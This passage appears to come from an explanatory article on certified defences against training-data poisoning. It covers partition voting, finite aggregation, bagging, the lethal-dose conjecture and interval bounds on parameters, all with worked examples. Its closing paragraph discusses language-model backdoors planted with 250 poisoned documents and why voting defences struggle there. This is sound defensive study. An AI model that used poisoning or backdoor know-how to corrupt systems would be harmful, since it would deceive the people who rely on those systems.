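Inserting or deleting an example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. The hash must depend only on the example itself, because if the system assigned examples by their position in the list, one insertion could shift all the later ones into different groups.

Suppose 50 models vote on an image, with 35 votes for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 5 for other classes. The attacker gains most by turning a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead of 25 by two. After 12 such changes, "cat" still wins by 23 to 22, so inserting or deleting up to 12 examples cannot change the winner, but a thirteenth change could. Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so this certificate covers six replacements.

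The argument holds whatever the poisoned examples look like and however the models respond to them, even if the attacker knows the hash function and every model. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the vote's prediction is correct and cannot be changed by any attack of a given size.

On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images. They used 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images, and clean accuracy was about 93%, compared with over 99% for ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, they certified at least half of the test images against nine inserted images, using 50 models trained on 1,000 images each. Clean accuracy was about 70%, compared with roughly 95% for a standard network trained on all the data.

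Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images but use labels only from its own group. With this version, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 600 label flips on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

### Overlapping groups and random samples

The basic certificate assumes that every poisoned example turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) made this assumption less pessimistic with finite aggregation. They divide the data into $kd$ small groups and train $kd$ models, each on $d$ of the groups. Each model is still trained on $1/k$ of the data, and each example is now used to train $d$ models.

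With $k = 50$ and $d = 16$, there are 800 models, and the same proportions as before give 560 votes for "cat", 160 for "dog" and 80 for other classes. The lead is 400. One poisoned example reaches 16 models and could reduce the lead by 32 if all of them voted "cat", so the certificate would again cover 12 examples. But the defender knows which models each group reaches. If no group reaches more than 12 models that voted "cat", one example can reduce the lead by at most $12 \times 2 + 4 = 28$, and the certificate covers 14 examples.

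Finite aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a set of German traffic signs, without reducing clean accuracy, but it requires $d$ times as many models. In *Run-Off Election* (2023), Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues gained up to three or four points without training more models, by holding a second vote between the two leading classes.

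Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data. Stability selection uses the same idea to choose features. If a model trains on 30 images drawn at random from 60,000, and 100 of the 60,000 are poisoned, the chance that its sample contains no poisoned image is

$$\left(1-\frac{100}{60{,}000}\right)^{30} \approx 0.951.$$

At most about 5% of the votes can then change, so a lead of ten percentage points is safe. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) certified 91.1% accuracy on MNIST against 100 modified, deleted or inserted examples. Their certificate is probabilistic because a finite number of models can only estimate how models trained on all possible samples would vote.

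Voting can tolerate only a limited number of poisoned examples. If a learner needs $m$ examples to predict reliably, a training set of $N$ examples supports at most $N/m$ separate models, and poisoning half of them can overturn any majority. With 50,000 images and 1,000 per model, even a unanimous vote tolerates fewer than 25 poisoned images. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than the order of $N/m$ poisoned examples. If they are right, certifying tolerance to more poisoning requires learners that need less data. They roughly doubled or tripled the number of poisoned examples certified as tolerable on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs by training the voting models with better data augmentation (altered copies of the images).

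### Bounding the parameters during training

Another kind of certificate uses a single model and bounds the parameters that poisoning could produce. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) compute a lower and an upper limit for every parameter at each training step, allowing for any poisoned data within the attacker's budget. A prediction is certified if it is the same for all parameters between the final limits. When the attacker can change examples by any amount, the learner also has to clip gradients to a maximum size, since otherwise a single example could move the parameters any distance.

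Suppose ten identical examples each have the gradient $w - 1$, training starts at $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.5, and the learner clips gradients to between −1 and 1. An attacker replaces one example. The average gradient at the first step is then between −1.0 and −0.8, so the weight after that step can be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.50. After the second step, the weight can be anywhere between 0.62 and 0.775.

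Simple interval arithmetic gives a wider range, from 0.575 to 0.82, because it combines the lowest possible weight with the gradient that belongs to the highest, although the two cannot occur together. The error grows with every step, and after five steps the calculated range is 1.20 wide, while the true range is 0.21 wide. The certificate is still valid but soon becomes too loose to be useful, so long training runs and large networks are difficult to certify this way. *MIBP-Cert* (2024), by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, gets tighter limits by solving an optimisation problem at each step, which takes much more computation.

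### Certified numbers and the size of real attacks

On CIFAR-10, the basic voting certificate protects half of the test set against up to nine inserted images, which is 0.02% of the training data. The metagradient attack of 2025 replaced 2.5%. Neither result shows how a voting system would perform when the poisoned share is between those two figures. It may do much better than its certificate guarantees, because the certificate is calculated as if the attacker could choose different poisoned examples for every test image, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

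The comparison is less favourable for attacks on a single prediction. Koh and Liang often needed to alter only one training image, while gradient matching altered more than a thousand ImageNet photographs. A certificate for nine images would cover Koh and Liang's attack but not gradient matching.

Splitting the data among many models adds computation mostly at prediction time. Fifty models that each see a fiftieth of the data take about as long to train as one model that sees all of it, but every prediction then requires running all 50, or 3,000 in the MNIST experiment. TRIM and SEVER repeat training a few times but produce a single model, so each prediction requires running only one.

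For language models, splitting the training data among voting models would leave each one with too little text. Only 250 poisoned documents were needed to create a backdoor that produced gibberish. To withstand 250 insertions, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text. Voting also works best with a short list of possible answers, but a language model can continue a text in a vast number of ways.
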